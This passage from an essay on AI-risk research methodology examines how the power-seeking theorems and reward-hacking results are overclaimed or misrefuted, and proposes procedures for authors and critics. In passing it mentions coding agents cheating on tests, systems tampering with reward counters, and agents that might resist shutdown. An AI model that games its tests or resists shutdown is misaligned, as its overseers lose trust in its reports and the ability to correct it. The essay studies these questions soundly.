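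The choice of weighting can turn average growth from negative to positive. The calculation included one year of high debt for New Zealand, when output fell by 7.6%, and 19 years for Britain, when growth averaged 2.4%. Counting the two countries equally gives an average of −2.6%, while counting the years equally gives 1.9%. With all the corrections, average growth above the 90% debt line was 2.2%.

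Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but defended their weighting. They pointed out that even in the corrected figures, growth was lower in countries with high debt. In a 2012 paper with Vincent Reinhart, they had also found a smaller gap, with growth of 2.3% during long periods of high debt and 3.5% otherwise. But the corrected figures no longer showed a sharp drop in growth at 90%, the threshold that had made the original paper so useful to politicians, and in 2014 three economists at the International Monetary Fund found no particular threshold beyond which growth prospects collapse. Economists still dispute how far debt slows growth and how far slow growth produces debt.

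These three cases were chosen because they are famous, so they can't show how often a worry survives the refutation of its model. People remember long, bitter disputes, and nobody keeps a list of the models that were refuted with little notice, along with the claims behind them. None of the three was a theorem, either. Reinhart and Rogoff made a mistake, and Mann and colleagues used a faulty procedure, whereas the proofs about power-seeking are correct. Nuclear winter is the closest match, since Turco and colleagues did a reasonable calculation for a world much simpler than the real one. But climate scientists could add the oceans and run the model again, and they understood oceans far better than anyone understands which goals a future AI system will have.

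The cases suggest checking, before formalizing a worry, how much support it would have without the model. The expectation of global warming had plenty, so its defenders could withstand a long dispute about tree rings. The 90% threshold had little support beyond a single calculation. The power-seeking worry is somewhere in between. The reasoning about the chess robot is older than the theorems and doesn't need them, so a defender who keeps using it can still make the argument if a theorem fails. But the claim that n/(n + 1) of goals favour staying switched on has no support outside the theorems, and a defender who persuades readers with that fraction should expect to lose them when they find out what it counts.

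## Writing theorems and refutations that claim only what they show

Someone who formalizes a worry and a critic who responds can both control how much their papers appear to claim, though not how readers will use the results. Part of the trouble in the power-seeking dispute began when theorists gave an ordinary word an exact definition. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had thought carefully about how to do that well.

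### From a vague word to an exact one

Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he set four requirements for the new concept. It should be similar enough to the old one to take over most of its uses, and the rules for using it should be exact. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that people can state many general laws or theorems with it, and it should be simple.

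He did not ask for close similarity. One of his examples was the word "fish", which once covered more or less any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that leaves whales out, because they could state more laws about the narrower group. This was a good decision, but anyone who reads a zoologist's law about fish in the old sense will wrongly apply it to whales.

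POWER also differs from what "power" means in everyday use. A castaway who builds a boat on an empty island gains POWER, because more futures are now within reach, but gains no power over anybody. The theorem covers this gain in reachable futures, while the worry is about power over people. However, the theorists had no clear informal concept to match, since, as Thorstad points out, few versions of the power-seeking argument discuss at any length what they mean by power.

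De Benedetto (2023) quotes Carnap's advice to make the old concept as clear as possible, with informal explanations and examples, before defining anything. De Benedetto adds that Carnap judged exactness relative to a task. POWER is exact enough for comparing shutdown with staying on in a small model, but it is unsuitable for judging whether an AI system would disempower people, however precise the formula, because the model contains no people.

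Carnap's requirements also conflict. An exact concept can't match a vague one everywhere, so a critic can always complain that the theorist has changed the subject. Staying close to the original idea can also make a formalization less revealing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares stayed closer to the original worry than Turner and colleagues did, and proved less surprising theorems. Some philosophers see a deeper paradox, that a formalization must resemble the original idea to be about it but must differ from it to reveal anything new. That is a little too strong, since a proof can also reveal unnoticed consequences of the original idea. Because some mismatch is unavoidable, a critic who finds one still has to show that it matters for the task.

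### Suggestive names

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers misled themselves and others by giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. He suggested that a researcher call the program's main loop G0034 instead, and see whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding. Turner quotes this memo in *Dreams of AI alignment* and makes the same complaint about AI safety. His list of misleading terms includes "agent", "utility" and even "power-seeking".

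Turner's favourite example is "reward", which he thinks names a training signal that systems can't be expected to want. But people want rewards, so the word makes it seem almost obvious that an AI will try to maximize its reward. Turner says he misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because of the idea that trained systems seek reward. He also thinks people would worry much less about systems tampering with their own reward counters if the number had a different name. He may be right, but researchers have caught coding agents cheating on tests, and renaming reward would not change that behaviour.

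One commenter replied that these terms aren't so bad once someone has used them in technical work for long enough. This is probably true of specialists, but it doesn't help an official who has seen only a paper's title.

McDermott's test also works on theorems. In their introduction, Turner and colleagues mention the hypothesis that intelligent agents seek power, and add that such agents "might gain power over humans". "Power" has its everyday sense there, and the sentence is reasonable. If a reader applies the sentence to the theorem, it becomes "agents that seek G0034 might gain power over humans", which plainly needs an argument.

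In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) call this kind of slippage between formal and informal claims "mathiness", a term they take from the economist Paul Romer. In their example from fairness research, words such as "opportunity" and "discrimination" now stand for simple statistics, which gives policymakers the wrong idea of how easy it is to build ethics into a system. They add that a bad name is hard to undo, because once a suggestive word has a technical meaning, later papers will confuse readers whether they keep the word or replace it.

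### A procedure for authors

1. State the informal argument first, in words, along with whatever else supports it. If the bridge claim fails, readers will then know what is left. Lipton and Steinhardt mention the paper that introduced Adam, a method for training neural networks, which included a theorem whose proof turned out to be wrong. People kept using Adam, because the case for it was that it worked well in experiments. An author has skipped this step if the introduction doesn't explain why anyone was worried before the theorem existed.

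2. List the bridge claims separately from the mathematical assumptions. Referees can check a proof, but they will easily miss a bridge claim that is scattered through the discussion. Lipton and Steinhardt praise the paper on dropout, another training method, for keeping its speculative comparison with sexual reproduction in a section headed "Motivation". The usual sign of trouble is a word such as "agent" that means a mathematical object in one sentence and a commercial product in the next.

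3. Say which assumptions trained systems violate, and why the result might survive. Critics will find the violations anyway, and an explanation gives them something to assess. Turner and colleagues expected their results to carry over because research brings learned policies closer to optimal ones, but that reason doesn't help with tasks that are not fully observable. An author who expects a result to generalize and gives no reason at all has skipped this step.

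4. Choose names that suggest no more than the definitions do. Readers will remember the name long after they have forgotten the definition. If the discussion section stops being persuasive when G0034 replaces the key term, the name was doing the work of an argument.

5. Test an assumption where possible, as Kwa and colleagues did with the tails of reward models. Even an unwelcome measurement tells readers more than a caveat does. It is a bad sign if the list of limitations includes something that the authors could have measured on a public model.

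6. Say what finding would count against the worry itself, as well as against the theorem. Otherwise nobody can tell whether new evidence should reassure them. For power-seeking, one such finding would be that capable agents with long-term goals routinely accept shutdown, even when it costs them the goal, nobody has told them to comply, and they don't suspect a test. An author who would treat every possible result as further cause for concern has skipped this step.

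Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), states one bridge claim clearly. It predicts that "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on", they will tend to seek power for most settings of that function. A reader who doubts that trained systems optimize that function, as Turner himself came to, can see that the prediction may not apply to them. The same passage makes another bridge claim without such a condition, that an agent in the real world can bring about far more outcomes if it gains power. That is plausible, but it depends on how one counts outcomes, as the Dreamland example showed.

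### A procedure for critics

1. Name the assumption, conclusion or bridge claim that the objection hits. An objection to the assumption of optimal policies leaves the chess robot alone, while evidence that trained systems never plan towards outcomes would affect both the theorem and the robot. A critic has skipped this step if the critique calls a theorem "refuted" but finds no fault in its proof and doesn't mention a bridge claim.

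2. Say whether the objection withdraws support, lowers belief or answers the worry. Each of these needs more argument than the one before it. A common sign of trouble is a verb that gets stronger on the way to the summary, so that "does not establish" in the body becomes "debunks" in the abstract.

3. Address the strongest informal version of the argument, or say that the critique doesn't address it. Readers will otherwise assume that the theorem was the whole case. A critic has probably skipped this step if the critique would read the same had nobody ever made the argument in words.

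Thorstad's 2026 paper follows nearly all of this, and it treats the informal argument separately from the theorem. He says the versions he examines represent "many, though perhaps not all" of the arguments for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He also mentions, but doesn't pursue, the objection that artificial agents may not be well modelled as having and optimizing goals, so a reader can see that his case doesn't depend on it. He is less careful at the end, where he moves from withdrawing support for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit to lowering belief in it without saying how much of anyone's belief rested on the arguments he examines.

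### An abstract and a rebuttal, rewritten

Suppose that someone has proved a theorem about proxies. In it, a score is the sum of true value, which follows a normal distribution, and an independent error with a heavy tail. As selection for a high score becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected outcomes returns to where it was before selection. This invented abstract claims far too much for it:

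> We prove that reward hacking is inevitable. As AI systems become more capable, they will exploit the errors in any reward function and destroy what people value. No system trained on learned rewards can be safe.

"Inevitable" drops both conditions on the error. "Any reward function" includes those whose errors are independent and light-tailed, for which stricter selection helps. "Destroy" is wrong even when the conditions hold, since average true value only returns to its starting point. AI systems do not appear in the theorem at all. A better abstract would be:

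> Suppose a score is the sum of a normally distributed true value and an independent, heavy-tailed error. We prove that as selection for a high score becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected outcomes returns to the average before selection. We have not tested whether the errors of trained reward models have this form, and the theorem does not cover errors that depend on true value.

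Now suppose that a critic examines two reward models and replies to the first abstract:

> The supposed proof of reward hacking assumes that errors have heavy tails. We tested two reward models and found that their errors do not. The fear that AI systems will game their objectives therefore rests on bad mathematics, and policymakers can ignore it.

The mathematics is fine. The critic has found evidence against a bridge claim, and only for two models. The last sentence also treats the worry as answered, although people had seen AI systems game their objectives before anybody wrote the theorem. The critic could have written:

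> The theorem applies to a reward model only if its errors have a heavy tail. We found no sign of a heavy tail in samples from two reward models, so the theorem gives no reason to expect this failure in them. We did not examine errors that depend on true value, or cases where AI systems have already gamed their rewards, and we draw no conclusion about how common such cases will be.

The overclaiming abstract and rebuttal contradict each other, and readers would probably take sides. The rewritten versions can both be true.

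### What the caution costs

The careful abstract is 74 words long, compared with 36 for the careless one. It is also duller, so someone skimming a hundred abstracts may well pass over it. Neutral names can also put readers off. Turner suggests replacing "optimal", at least in private thought, with "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations". A paper full of such phrases would be almost unreadable. He also had a point when he said that an author can hedge too much.

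The caution may not even reach most readers. Lipton and Steinhardt describe an image recognition paper that limited its claim of human-level performance to one set of images. Other papers were worded less carefully, and popular articles kept reporting that image classifiers surpass human abilities.

Many people now read research through AI summaries, which can lose qualifications too. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 such summaries with the original texts, looking for broadened conclusions, such as a claim about the patients in a trial that became a claim about patients in general. For medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by human experts. Asking for accuracy did not reliably help. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad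 conclusion. So did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them when the researchers simply asked for a summary, and 80 when they also told it to avoid inaccuracies. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 31 and 24.

These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and none of the texts was a theorem about AI, so the figures may not apply to current models or to this subject. The figures still suggest that authors shouldn't rely on a caveat in a separate sentence, because a summary can easily leave it out. It is probably safer to put the most important condition in both the title and the sentence that states the result.

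"Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power" makes a general claim about optimal policies without quantifying it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Generics in science communication* that such claims can lead people to overgeneralize, especially when different audiences interpret them differently. "For Optimal Agents, Most Rearrangements of Reward Favour Keeping Options Open" would have been closer to the theorem, although even "most" would need a footnote, because the paper counts a tie as "most". That title would also have been much harder to remember, and fewer people might have read the paper.

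Critics have an easier job here, because a limited claim can still make a good title. Thorstad called his 2024 paper "What power-seeking theorems do not show", and someone who remembers only the title will not think that he had answered the worry about AI risk.
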